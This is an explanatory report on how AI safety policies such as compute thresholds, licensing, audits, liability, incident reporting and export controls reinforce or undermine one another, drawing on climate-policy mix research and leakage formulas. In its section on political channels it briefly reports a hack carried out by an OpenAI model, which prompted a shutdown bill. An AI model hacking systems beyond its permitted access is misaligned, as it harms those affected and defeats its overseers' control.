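# How AI safety policies reinforce or undermine one another

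## The policy instruments and what it means for them to interact

AI safety policy is the laws, regulations and programmes that governments use to try to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause. A policy instrument is a single tool that a government uses to change behaviour, such as a licence, a tax or a liability rule. A policy mix is the set of instruments that apply to the same activity at the same time.

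Most of the policy instruments under debate in 2026 apply to a small group of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One such company may have to publish a safety plan, report incidents to a state, hire an outside auditor and answer in court for damage, while its chip supplier needs government permission to sell the same chips abroad. Some recent bills in the US Congress combine several of these duties. A combination may achieve more or less than its parts would separately, depending on how the instruments affect one another. For example, a reporting rule might provide evidence for liability claims, or a federal law might override a stronger state law.

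### The main instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It affects only developers who cross it, and it takes effect before any harm occurs. Many other instruments include a compute threshold because it identifies the models to which their duties apply, though it imposes no duties itself. The information it needs is easy to collect by regulatory standards. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, points out that cloud companies already meter their customers' computation in order to bill them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute as a stand-in for capability that regulators can detect, withhold and count more easily than capability itself. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025,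 uses training compute in its test of who counts as a frontier developer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), governments designed the existing compute instruments around training and typically assumed nothing about the computation used when people run a model, which leaves a gap.

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission, on stated conditions, before training or releasing a model. It applies before harm occurs, so the regulator has the difficult task of judging from tests and documents how a model will behave before many people have used it. LawAI warns that preventive rules like this require predictions about harm and may be too broad for a technology with so many uses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before an advanced model's release. A bill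 from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply earlier, during development. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term its secretary could redefine as the technology changes.

In an audit, an outside party assesses a developer's safety practices or claims. The duty falls on the developer, who has to give the auditor inside access to models, records and staff. Auditors need this access because outsiders can rarely see whether a company's internal practice matches its public commitments. Audits mostly happen before harm, though a government could also order one afterwards. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers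 until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verification organisations to examine models.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A legislature can place that duty on the developer, the firm that built a product on the model, or the user. LawAI counts liability as both response and prevention, because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. A court must determine whether harm occurred, what caused it and, under a negligence rule, whether the defendant took reasonable care. Victims bear the loss until the court decides, and some may never recover it, such as people who cannot afford a lawyer or thousands who each lost a little. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste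 Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell a government body when something has gone wrong. Much of its value lies in preventing the next incident. It relies on the developer, who may be the only one with the relevant information, to notice the incident and recognise that the law covers it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, both require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for failing to comply.

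Export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips abroad. They apply to the seller rather than the foreign developer whose progress the government hopes to slow, and they take effect long before any harm occurs. An export licence permits a particular sale abroad and is unrelated to the licensing of models. The chip market is concentrated enough to police, as LawAI puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent. Officials need to know who is buying the chips and where they end up, which is much harder to find out. The United States first announced controls on advanced chips in late 2022 and later said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of other chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

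### Defining and measuring an interaction

Suppose that someone could put a number on risk. Let S(A) be the reduction in risk that instrument A achieves alone, S(B) the reduction that B achieves alone, and S(AB) the reduction with both in force. The interaction between them is

S(AB) − S(A) − S(B).

The table shows the possible outcomes for a risk of 100 when instrument A alone would remove 50 and instrument B alone would remove 30.

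| Outcome | Condition | Example of S(AB) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | More than S(A) + S(B) | 90 |
| No interaction | Exactly S(A) + S(B) | 80 |
| Partial overlap | Less than the sum, more than the better one alone | 65 |
| Full redundancy | Equal to the better one alone | 50 |
| Undermining | Less than the better one alone | 40 |

van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Effective Climate-Policy Mix*, draw nearly the same distinctions for climate policy, under the names of positive, zero and negative synergy, with "backfire" for what the table lists as undermining. The word "complementary" needs some care across these literatures. They keep it for the case of zero interaction, whereas economists commonly call two instruments complements when each achieves more in the other's presence, and substitutes when each achieves less.

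Two instruments often have a negative interaction even though neither weakens the other. For example, if two independent safeguards each stop half of the risk that reaches them, the first cuts a risk of 100 to 50, and the second cuts the remaining 50 to 25. Each alone would have removed 50, and together they remove 75, so the interaction is 75 − 50 − 50 = −25. The second safeguard still stops half of what reaches it, but it removes less risk than it would alone because the first has already removed some.

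The same thing happens with any pair of independent safeguards. If they stop shares *a* and *b* of a risk R, then

S(AB) = R(a + b − ab),

and the interaction is −Rab. It becomes more negative as the safeguards get better. Two that each stop 80 percent leave only 4 out of 100, an excellent result by most standards, with an interaction of −64. Reinforcement in the additive sense is impossible for such a pair, because the two separate effects already add up to 160 and there is only 100 to remove.

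A better check for interference is to compare the share of the remaining risk that the second instrument removes with the share it removes when used alone. In the example of the two halves, B removes 50 percent of whatever risk is present, with or without A. If B instead removed 40 of the 50 that A leaves, the total would be 90 and the interaction would still be negative, at −10, even though A had made B much more effective. If B removed only 10 of those 50, its success rate would have dropped from a half to a fifth. A would have weakened B, although the pair would still remove more risk than either instrument alone. Both cases count as partial overlap in the table. The additive figure is still the right one for a government deciding whether a second instrument is worth its cost, but it is a poor guide to whether one instrument has weakened another.

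Independent safeguards can never undermine one another. If S(AB) falls below what the better instrument achieves alone, one rule must have disabled or weakened the other, or caused new behaviour that adds risk back. Full redundancy is harder to judge from the numbers, because an instrument that adds nothing while another works may still be worth keeping if it would still work when the other failed.

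To measure an interaction properly, a researcher needs to compare four situations: neither instrument, A only, B only, and both. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that few studies of climate policy include all four. Interactions between AI safety laws are even harder to measure, so for now the formula mainly serves to define terms. Most of these laws are new or still in draft, the most important harms are rare, and there is no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. For example, a licence may reduce accidents while an export control reduces a rival state's capabilities, and the two instruments could reinforce each other on one of these risks and undermine each other on the other.

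### Why use several instruments at all

Economists once held that a single problem needs only one policy instrument. Lehmann (2008), in *Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control*, associates this view with Arthur Pigou and John Dales, who argued that a single tax or system of tradable permits could correct a pollution problem efficiently. They assumed that markets otherwise worked perfectly and that policies cost nothing to run, in which case a second instrument would be redundant at best.

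The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen supplied a simple reason for using more. Tinbergen's rule, from 1952, holds that a government needs at least one instrument for each target it wants to hit. The logic is that of simultaneous equations. Let two targets, *y₁* and *y₂*, each depend on two instruments, *z₁* and *z₂*:

y₁ = a·z₁ + b·z₂

y₂ = c·z₁ + d·z₂

A government with only one instrument can hit one target but must accept whatever happens to the other. A second instrument lets it hit both, provided that *ad* differs from *bc*. If *ad* equals *bc*, the two instruments move the targets in the same proportions, so the second can do nothing that the first could not, and this can easily be true of two separate statutes.

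Preventing accidents and compensating victims are separate targets. A licence may help prevent accidents but does not compensate anyone, so a government that cares about both has a reason to add liability, even if the two instruments do nothing for each other. In *More birds than stones*, Fischer, Hübler and Schenker (2021) state the principle in terms of market failures (cases where private dealings leave everyone worse off than they could be), saying that there should be at least as many instruments as failures. Lehmann describes how one failure can aggravate another. Buyers who would prefer clean goods cannot tell which ones are clean, so they buy the cheaper, dirtier ones, and pollution gets worse. AI plausibly has the same pair of failures, since developers do not bear all the harm that their models cause and most customers cannot inspect a model's safety for themselves. Liability addresses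 the first problem, and an audit addresses the second.

Tinbergen's rule takes for granted that a government can use each instrument freely. Second-best theory deals with the case where it cannot. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one of the conditions for an ideal outcome is out of reach, then meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer desirable. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, goes back over an example from the original article. A small country produces good X and imports Y and Z at fixed prices. There is a tariff on Z that nobody can remove, so people buy too little Z and too much X. What is the best tariff on Y? Without the tariff on Z, the answer would be zero. With it, the answer depends on what people consume together:

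- If Y goes with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, because it also discourages the overconsumption of X.
- If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff lies between zero and the tariff on Z.
- If Y goes with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y, which draws people back towards Z.

So a tax that looks like a mistake on its own can offset part of the harm caused by another. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, apply this argument to combinations of environmental policies. They find that using several instruments together can be justified when there are several market failures and a government can correct only some of them at a time, or when constraints, often political ones, prevent the ideal policy. By analogy, a court cannot collect more from an AI company than the company owns. If legislators cannot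 get around that limit, a licensing rule that would be unnecessary under perfect liability may be justified.

This argument is easy to abuse, since a lawmaker can defend almost any set of rules by pointing to some failure that nobody can fix. Bennear and Stavins themselves say that the theory does not justify every mix in actual use. Lipsey doubts that anyone could calculate a second-best optimum for a whole economy, and recommends piecemeal improvements based on theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement about the specific case. Each instrument also takes staff and money to run, as van den Bergh and colleagues point out, and may bring distortions of its own. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, call the habit of adopting every instrument that seems to fit "smorgasbordism", and advise using the smallest number that will achieve the result. Second-best theory defeats the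 blanket objection to an extra instrument, but whoever proposes one still has to say which failure it makes up for.

### Four channels of interaction

One policy instrument can alter the effect of another by changing behaviour, the flow of information, the legal position, or political support. Distinguishing these mechanisms is useful because each requires different evidence.

Economists usually think of policy instruments as interacting through behaviour. A company responds to one instrument, and its response changes the conditions in which the other operates. LawAI mentions the possibility that limits on Chinese firms' access to chips may have pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient algorithms. If that is right, export controls also somewhat weakened compute thresholds, because a developer who needs less computation to reach a dangerous capability can stay below the threshold. This is a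 conjecture about one company, and developers have commercial reasons to seek efficiency anyway.

Information can pass from one instrument to another without changing how the regulated company operates. Under the Toxic Release Inventory in the United States, companies disclose their emissions, and Gunningham and Sinclair describe how insurers, financial markets and environmental groups can use the figures to put pressure on the worst performers. Insurers, auditors and courts could use AI incident reports similarly. But a company that expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to file fewer of them or write them more vaguely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who may read the reports and how likely a regulator is to discover an incident that a company didn't report.

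Legal effect is more abrupt, because one law can make another unenforceable. The main example is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Suppose a state law alone would remove 30 units of risk and a federal law alone would remove 20. If the federal law displaces the state law, the two together remove 20, which is undermining by the definition above. In June 2026 two House members released a draft bill of this general kind. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

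Preemption need not leave the public less safe, however. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would add a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. These could well outweigh the state duties it removed. By December the direction had changed, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier bills (MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER) would preempt stronger state laws.

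Effects through political support take longer, and they influence whether the second instrument is adopted at all. A law that visibly works may make the next one easier to pass by building confidence in the regulator, while a weak law may make it harder by satisfying the public's demand for action. The formula for S(AB) leaves out these effects because it assumes both instruments are in place. Incidents can also prompt new laws. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, following a hack by an OpenAI model, House members unveiled a bill in July 2026 to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. An incident prompted that bill, not an earlier policy. But reporting rules help determine which incidents legislators hear about, so it is reasonable to expect them to influence what legislators propose next, though a single episode cannot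 show how strongly.

### Research on AI policy mixes

Very little research directly addresses how AI policies interact. The closest match by title is *Policy mix framework for AI regulation*, published online in the journal *Information Development* in July 2025. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties who anticipate one another's choices, to analyse risk-based direct regulation alongside standardisation. The analysis is theoretical, covers only this pairing, and does not measure what happened under an actual pair of laws.

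Four other works address related questions, but none estimates S(AB) for two AI safety instruments. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) uses the idea of policy mixes to assess how well national strategies match their instruments to their aims. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats each country's laws, strategies and voluntary guidance as a portfolio, but scores what the provisions promise on paper rather than their combined effect on risk. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) formally models how companies respond to policy, but the policies it covers are rules to promote competition and subsidies for compute. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, considers both direct state control of AI and government influence over how concentrated private power becomes, and notes that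 analysts rarely examine the two together. Measured interactions therefore have to come from older fields of regulation, and climate policy has the most.

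## What climate research found about combining policies

Climate researchers have come closest to measuring how policies combine, because countries count their carbon dioxide emissions every year and governments have tried thousands of measures. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review, collected about 450 estimates from 187 after-the-fact studies. The median estimate was a reduction in emissions of about 5 percent a year compared with no policy. Most evaluation methods isolate one policy, but governments usually adopt several. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used a different method to compare single policies with mixes across 41 countries.

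### How the researchers found the large reductions

The data came from an OECD database of about 1,500 policies that governments in 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. The database covers 48 types of policy instrument in four sectors, and the 41 countries produced 81 percent of global emissions in 2019.

Researchers usually evaluate a policy by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. This doesn't work with 1,500 policies, because every country has adopted at least one and none is left for comparison. Stechemesser and colleagues therefore first looked for sudden, lasting falls in one country's emissions in one sector, relative to other countries, and then checked which policies that country had introduced around that time.

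Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, set out the general form of this kind of model. In simplified notation it is

y(i,t) = baseline(i,t) + Σₛ γ(i,s)·step(s,t) + error(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the logarithm of emissions in country *i* and year *t*. The climate study's baseline predicts emissions from economic output, population, weather and the country's own trend. The term step(s,t) is 0 before year *s* and 1 from then on, so γ(i,s) measures a lasting shift starting in year *s*. For example, a γ of −0.22 means that emissions ran about 20 percent below the baseline from that year. The 27 countries and 21 years give 567 observations, and the model allows a separate step for nearly every one, 486 in total. Ordinary regression cannot estimate so many steps reliably, so an algorithm discards all but the few that the data strongly support.

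Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 such breaks.

| Sector | Breaks | Average fall in emissions | Share of policy-matched breaks with a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% | 60% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% | 94% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% | 54% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% | 67% |
| All | 69 | 19.4% | 70% |

Of the 69 breaks, 63 came within about two years of at least one government policy starting or becoming stricter. These 63 are the study's successful interventions, and their total reduction was between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

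Emissions from Britain's electricity sector fell sharply in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier research gave most of the credit to the minimum carbon price that the government introduced for power producers in 2013. Matching the drops to policies in the database shows that Britain had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewable power and announced an end to coal plants.

Several popular policy instruments coincided with larger emissions reductions when combined with others than when used alone. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs (of fossil-fuel heating, for instance) coincided with an average fall in emissions of about 32 percent as part of a mix and about 13 percent alone. Energy labels and cuts to fossil fuel subsidies appeared among the large reductions only as parts of a mix. Taxation, which here includes emissions trading as well as carbon and fuel taxes, was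 the only instrument whose average effect alone was about as large as in a mix, or larger, in every sector. A likely reason is that taxes affect a wider range of behavior. A building code affects new buildings, whereas a fuel tax also gives people in old ones a reason to turn down the heating.

In the electricity sector of developing economies, about 13 percent of the policies were pricing measures, but none coincided with a large reduction in emissions. The OECD's *What works? Groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) gives low prices as part of the reason. Stechemesser and colleagues point to power markets that are not open to competition, where a price signal may not reach the people who choose the fuel. They found only 21 breaks in developing economies, so any conclusion about those countries rests on few cases.

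### What a study of successes can show

The 70 percent figure means little without knowing how common policy mixes were where emissions did not fall, because many breaks would have two or more policies nearby by chance. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector of each country would get one about every 2.7 years. With random timing at that rate, about 84 percent of five-year windows (a given year plus two on either side) would contain at least one policy, and about 65 percent of those would contain two or more. The actual figures for the breaks are 91 and 70 percent. This calculation is crude, since real policies cluster, and it depends on the window. With three years instead of five, the chance figures drop to 67 and 45 percent.

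The comparison of effect sizes is better evidence, but it also leaves out the failures. In an invented example, ten countries ban fossil heating and do nothing else, and five of them cut emissions by 13 percent. Another hundred combine the ban with a subsidy, and five of those cut emissions by 32 percent. Emissions in the other countries don't change. Among the successes, the mix looks far better. Averaged over every country that tried each policy, the ban alone cut emissions by 6.5 percent and the mix by 1.6 percent. The real failure rates may be very different, but a comparison among successes would give the same result whatever they were.

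A larger effect in a mix also does not establish reinforcement, meaning a positive interaction S(AB) − S(A) − S(B). If a ban alone cuts emissions by 13 percent and a mix cuts them by 32, the interaction is positive only if the other instruments would have cut them by less than 19 percent without the ban. The result for taxation suggests redundancy instead, because if a tax cuts emissions as much alone as it does alongside a ban, the ban has added nothing. The averages come from different countries with policies of different strictness, so comparing them cannot show whether the policies reinforce one another. Stechemesser and colleagues call their comparisons "suggestive evidence" and say they cannot rule out that one policy in a mix produces most of the effect or that another weakens it.

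Outside experts mostly criticised the method for what it misses. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, a collection of comments for journalists, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated to date but objected that it leaves out thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative, often self-reinforcing effect. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London noted that most climate policies work slowly, for example by making new equipment more efficient. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created the country's carbon budgets without causing a sharp break in emissions. Stechemesser and colleagues partly address these objections in the paper. They accept that they cannot measure minor effects (the smallest fall they could detect was between 4.5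 and 13 percent), and argue that large reductions matter most given how far emissions still have to fall.

That answer is a reasonable defence of searching for large effects, but it doesn't support headlines such as the University of Oxford's *96% of Climate Policy Since 1998 Failed*. The remaining 4 percent comes from dividing 63 reductions by 1,500 policies, although most of the reductions involved several policies. A policy that cut emissions by 3 percent would also count as a failure.

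The list of breaks also depends somewhat on the statistical method. Stechemesser and colleagues got similar results with other selection algorithms and model specifications. Konrad and colleagues applied a new method to European road transport and broadly confirmed an earlier study of this type, but found breaks that it had missed. They also show that the exact year of a break is hard to recover, because steps in neighbouring years look almost the same in the data. This matters when several policies arrive close together and researchers have to rely on timing to decide which one to credit.

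Studies of whole national portfolios can capture gradual changes in emissions as well as sudden breaks, but they provide weaker evidence about causes. In *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) examined 3,917 policies in 43 countries and estimated that the policies reduced 2022 emissions by 3.1 billion tonnes. The break study found a smaller total, and they attribute the difference to slow, cumulative effects that a search for breaks misses. They also found that emissions per unit of economic output fell faster in countries that specialised in certain types of instrument. Estonia relied mostly on economic instruments and Israel on regulation, and both did relatively well.

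Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. *Climate action* (2026), a release from LMU Munich, reports that a team evaluated 1,737 policies in 40 countries and found a diverse mix more effective than reliance on individual measures. The two findings could both be true, since a country can have many policies that are mostly of one type. But together they give little support to the idea that variety is valuable in itself, and which instruments a government combines probably matters more than how many kinds it uses.

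### Why instruments might reinforce one another

Stechemesser and colleagues offer several explanations for why policy mixes had larger effects, but did not test them separately. The most familiar is that different policies correct different market failures. In *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, Scott and Stechemesser give the standard climate policy for each failure: a carbon price for the damage that emissions cause, research funding because inventors cannot capture all the benefits of their ideas, and targeted incentives where old technology is entrenched. The policies in such a mix reinforce one another only if correcting one failure makes it easier to correct another. For example, a carbon price cuts emissions more when research has already produced a clean alternative.

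Different policy instruments can also influence different people. Industrial companies watch their costs closely and tend to respond to prices, which may be why pricing alone accounted for 43 percent of the successes in the industry sector of developed economies. Households often give too little weight to future fuel bills when they buy a car or a boiler. A purchase subsidy can influence that decision where a fuel tax does not, while the tax still affects how much they use the car or boiler afterwards. Stechemesser and colleagues found the most scope for combining policies in buildings and transport, which have many private consumers.

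A price can also limit rebound, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper to run. If a car burns 8 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres and fuel is €1.50 a litre, driving 100 kilometres costs €12. An efficiency standard that cuts consumption to 6 litres lowers the cost to €9, and some people will drive more. A tax of 50 cents a litre brings the cost back to €12 and removes that incentive. The tax helps the standard deliver more of its intended saving, which is one of the clearer ways that one policy can reinforce another.

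The last explanation is credibility. *Policy Mixes for Addressing Environmental Challenges* (Rogge and Song, 2023) defines it as how far the people a policy targets believe and trust in it. A company that builds a power plant has to guess what the rules will be decades later. A future government can easily cut one subsidy, but a subsidy together with a carbon price and a legal target is harder to undo, so investors may act on it sooner. Consistent with this, Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found that each additional policy was associated with about 0.15 percent lower emissions per unit of output in countries with an absolute emissions target measured from 1990. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero in countries without such a target. Governments that adopt firm targets may already have been more committed to cutting emissions, which weakens the evidence for the credibility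 explanation.

### A modest price alongside a standard

A mix can also achieve the same emissions reduction at lower cost. Dimanchev and Knittel (2023), in *Designing climate policy mixes*, extended earlier economic theory and ran two energy system models to compare ways of reaching an emissions goal with a low-carbon standard, a carbon price or a combination of the two. Using the price for 20 percent of the reductions and the standard for the rest cut costs by 32 to 57 percent compared with the standard alone. An even split cut them by 60 to 81 percent, which made it 71 to 88 percent as cost-effective as a price alone.

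So the first 20 percentage points of reliance on pricing helped more than the next 30. A simplified example shows why. A clean electricity standard mainly makes companies build clean plants, while a price also rewards other responses, such as using less power. Suppose a country must cut 100 tonnes of emissions, and the cost of each way of doing so is the square of the tonnes it cuts.

- With everything from new plants, the cost is 100² = 10,000.
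- With 20 tonnes from saving power, it is 80² + 20² = 6,800.
- With an even split, it is 50² + 50² = 5,000.

The first 20 tonnes save 3,200 and the next 30 only 1,800, because the price initially brings in very cheap emissions cuts that replace the most expensive ones required by the standard. A government that cannot pass a high carbon price can therefore still get much of the benefit from a low one. But these results come from models, and the benefit they measure is lower cost. They do not show that a real pair of policies cut emissions by more than the sum of what each would cut alone.

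### When another instrument adds only cost

The same two kinds of instrument can combine badly if the price comes from a cap. In a cap-and-trade system, a government fixes total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Fankhauser, Hepburn and Park (2010), in *Combining multiple climate policy instruments*, warned that adding a carbon tax to such a system may leave the overall price of emitting unchanged. Suppose permits trade at €30 a tonne. If the government adds a tax of €10, companies will pay only €20 for a permit. Emitting a tonne still costs them €30, and emissions stay at the cap, unless the tax is so high that companies no longer want all the permits.

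Generous support for renewable power under an emissions cap lowers demand for permits and therefore their price, so other companies have less reason to cut emissions. Fankhauser and colleagues concluded that this probably raises costs without reducing emissions, an outcome now known as the waterbed effect. They recommended building support for the permit price into the trading system, for instance by refusing to auction permits below a minimum price.

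Later researchers largely accept the warning for a fixed cap on emissions. Scott and Stechemesser write that adding other policies under a fixed cap may not reduce emissions further, because the number of permits stays the same. They add that a carbon tax keeps its incentive to cut emissions whatever other policies do, and that a cap can adjust. For example, the European Union now has a reserve that withdraws permits when demand falls. The break study doesn't fully capture the problem, because it measures each country's emissions separately. Britain's fall in power emissions counts as a success even if companies elsewhere in the European system used some of the permits that British plants no longer needed.

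### What AI policy lacks for such a study

A comparable study of AI laws would need something to count in place of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Incident reports are the obvious candidate, but a reporting law can increase the number of reports while reducing the number of incidents. For the most serious harms, a country may record none before or after a law, so there would be no change to detect. There is also no accepted baseline, because nobody has a model of how much harm AI systems would cause without regulation, whereas economic output and weather predict emissions fairly well. AI systems also change every few months.

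Even fifty jurisdictions with AI laws could provide only a handful of independent cases, which would make it hard to find comparison groups. The climate study could compare Britain's power stations with those of other countries because each country has its own. But there are few frontier developers, and they release the same models in many places. If a California law leads a company to make a model safer, people in Texas and France may get the safer model too, so neither place can show what would have happened without the law.

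Part of this problem will ease as more years of data come in. The version of the step model that Konrad and colleagues use cannot place a break in the first two years of a series, where a lasting shift looks the same as the country's normal level, or in the last year, where it looks the same as a single odd year. Even if a suitable outcome existed, the model could not detect the effect of a law that began to work in 2026 until the figures for 2027 were in. Researchers could measure narrower things sooner, such as how quickly developers report incidents or how often auditors find that a company has departed from its published safety plan. These measures could show whether one rule improves compliance with another, though a company can comply fully with two rules that do little to reduce risk.

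## How one policy's gains can reappear elsewhere

A policy can succeed where a government applies it but achieve much less in total, as may have happened when Britain's power emissions fell. This can happen when production moves to a neighbour that the policy does not cover, or when spare permits let other companies emit more.

### A coal phase-out under a fixed cap

Under cap-and-trade, companies must hand in one permit for every tonne they emit, and the permit price settles where demand for permits equals supply. The EU's Emissions Trading System works this way for power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping.

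Suppose the cap is 1,000 tonnes and permits trade at €60. One country closes coal plants that emitted 100 tonnes, and wind farms replace their output. At €60, companies now want only 900 permits, so the price falls. At €50, a cement works that had planned to clean up its kiln may find it cheaper to keep emitting and buy permits. The price stops falling once companies like this one have taken up all 100 spare permits. Total emissions are then back at 1,000 tonnes, despite the coal plant closures.

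The waterbed effect is the share of a policy's reduction that disappears because others use the permits it freed. In this example it is 100 percent. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022) explain in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices* that the name comes from how pressing down on a waterbed in one place leaves the total volume of water the same. They suggest that the 2009 recession had this kind of effect in Europe, where lower demand may have helped keep permits cheap for almost a decade but, under the fixed cap of the time, did not reduce the total that companies were allowed to emit.

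A government can prevent the effect by cancelling the permits that the plants it closes would have used. Germany has done this on a small scale. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) lists 514,000 permits that Germany voluntarily cancelled instead of selling. Cheap permits may also help solve the problem by making it easier for governments to agree on a lower cap later. Most economic models of the waterbed effect leave this out and take the rules of the trading system as given.

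### Leakage and the waterbed effect in one formula

*Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2025) gives the clearest account of how the two effects combine. It studies policies that one country adopts for one sector, such as electricity, when a wider carbon price already covers that sector.

Let Δhome be the change in emissions in the country that adopts the policy, and Δothers the change in the other countries, both at an unchanged permit price. Leakage is the share of the home reduction that reappears in the other countries:

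L = −Δothers / Δhome

The policy therefore changes the total demand for permits by (1 − L) × Δhome. The permit price then adjusts, and the waterbed effect W is the share of this change in demand that the adjustment cancels out. The final change in total emissions is

Δtotal = (1 − L)(1 − W) × Δhome.

van Benthem, Perino and Ritz (2025), in *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce Emissions?*, give an example in which a coal phase-out cuts a country's emissions by 100 tons. A third of the cut reappears as equally dirty power from a neighbour, which leaves 67. With a waterbed effect of 50 percent, the total falls by about 33.

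The distinction between L and W matters because the remedies differ. If W is 1, no national policy in the system can reduce total emissions, so only a change to the trading system will help. If L is 1, the problem is with the particular policy, and another one might work well.

The fraction of the reduction in home emissions that shows up in total emissions is R = (1 − L)(1 − W). When R is between 0 and 1, total emissions fall, but by less than home emissions. When R is above 1, emissions also fall in other countries, so the total falls by more than home emissions. When R is below 0, total emissions rise even though home emissions have fallen.

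Perino and colleagues applied the formula to several European policies, using an estimated waterbed effect of 0.21 for 2020. The table shows how much each policy would change total emissions for every 100 tonnes it cuts at home.

| Policy | L | Change in demand for permits | Change in total emissions | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German support for renewable power | −0.50 | −150 | −119 | 1.19 |
| German coal phase-out | 0.55 | −45 | −36 | 0.36 |
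| Dutch carbon price floor for electricity | 0.85 | −15 | −12 | 0.12 |
| Price floor with dirty imports (hypothetical) | 1.33 | +33 | +26 | −0.26 |

These figures are rough, and the evidence behind them varies. The leakage estimate for German renewables comes from a statistical analysis of actual electricity data. The Dutch estimate comes from a model of power stations, in which the price floor cuts Dutch emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but European emissions by only 4 million. As of mid-2024, the Dutch floor had no effect in practice because the European permit price was above it.

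A Dutch tax on air travel shows leakage more directly. In July 2008, the Netherlands began charging €11.25 for a short flight and €45 for a long one. Perino and colleagues cite an estimate that Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost nearly two million passengers because of the tax, while about a million more Dutch travellers flew from foreign airports. Leakage was therefore roughly 50 percent. The government abolished the tax after a year.

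A policy can have an R above 1 and still fail to reinforce the trading system, meaning that the interaction, S(AB) − S(A) − S(B), is not positive. If German renewable support had the same local effect and the same leakage without a trading system, it would cut total emissions by 150 tonnes for every 100 at home. With the system in place, it cuts only a further 119. The interaction is therefore −31, even though the support still reduces total emissions by more than it reduces them at home.

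### Why some policies leak and others do the opposite

The coal phase-out and the price floor both act on supply, by closing domestic power stations or making them more expensive to run. Electricity becomes scarcer and its price rises, so power stations in neighbouring countries produce more to fill the gap. For a policy that simply removes production, the model gives

L = (e_n / e_h) × m / (m + D/S)

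where e_n and e_h are the emissions per unit of output of the neighbours and the home country, m is the neighbours' share of the market, D is how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and S is how strongly the neighbours expand production. D and S are elasticities, so S = 5 means that a 1 percent higher price brings 5 percent more output.

With m = 0.2, D = 0.5, S = 5 and equally clean producers, leakage L is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67 percent. If the neighbours can expand much less (S = 1), leakage drops to about 29 percent. The neighbours never replace all of the lost output in this model, because the higher price leads people to use less power. But in the hypothetical case in the table, where S = 5 and the neighbours' power is twice as dirty, leakage doubles from 67 to 133 percent and total demand for permits goes up.

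A carbon price leaks less than a closure when companies have cheap ways to clean up. It encourages them to emit less per unit of output as well as to produce less, and emitting less per unit leaves no lost output for competitors to replace. In one example from Perino and colleagues, this reduces leakage from 133 to 60 percent. Covering a wider area also reduces leakage. In one set of estimates they cite, a carbon price floor covering the Netherlands alone leaks 85 percent, while one that also covers Belgium, Luxembourg, France and Germany leaks 61 percent.

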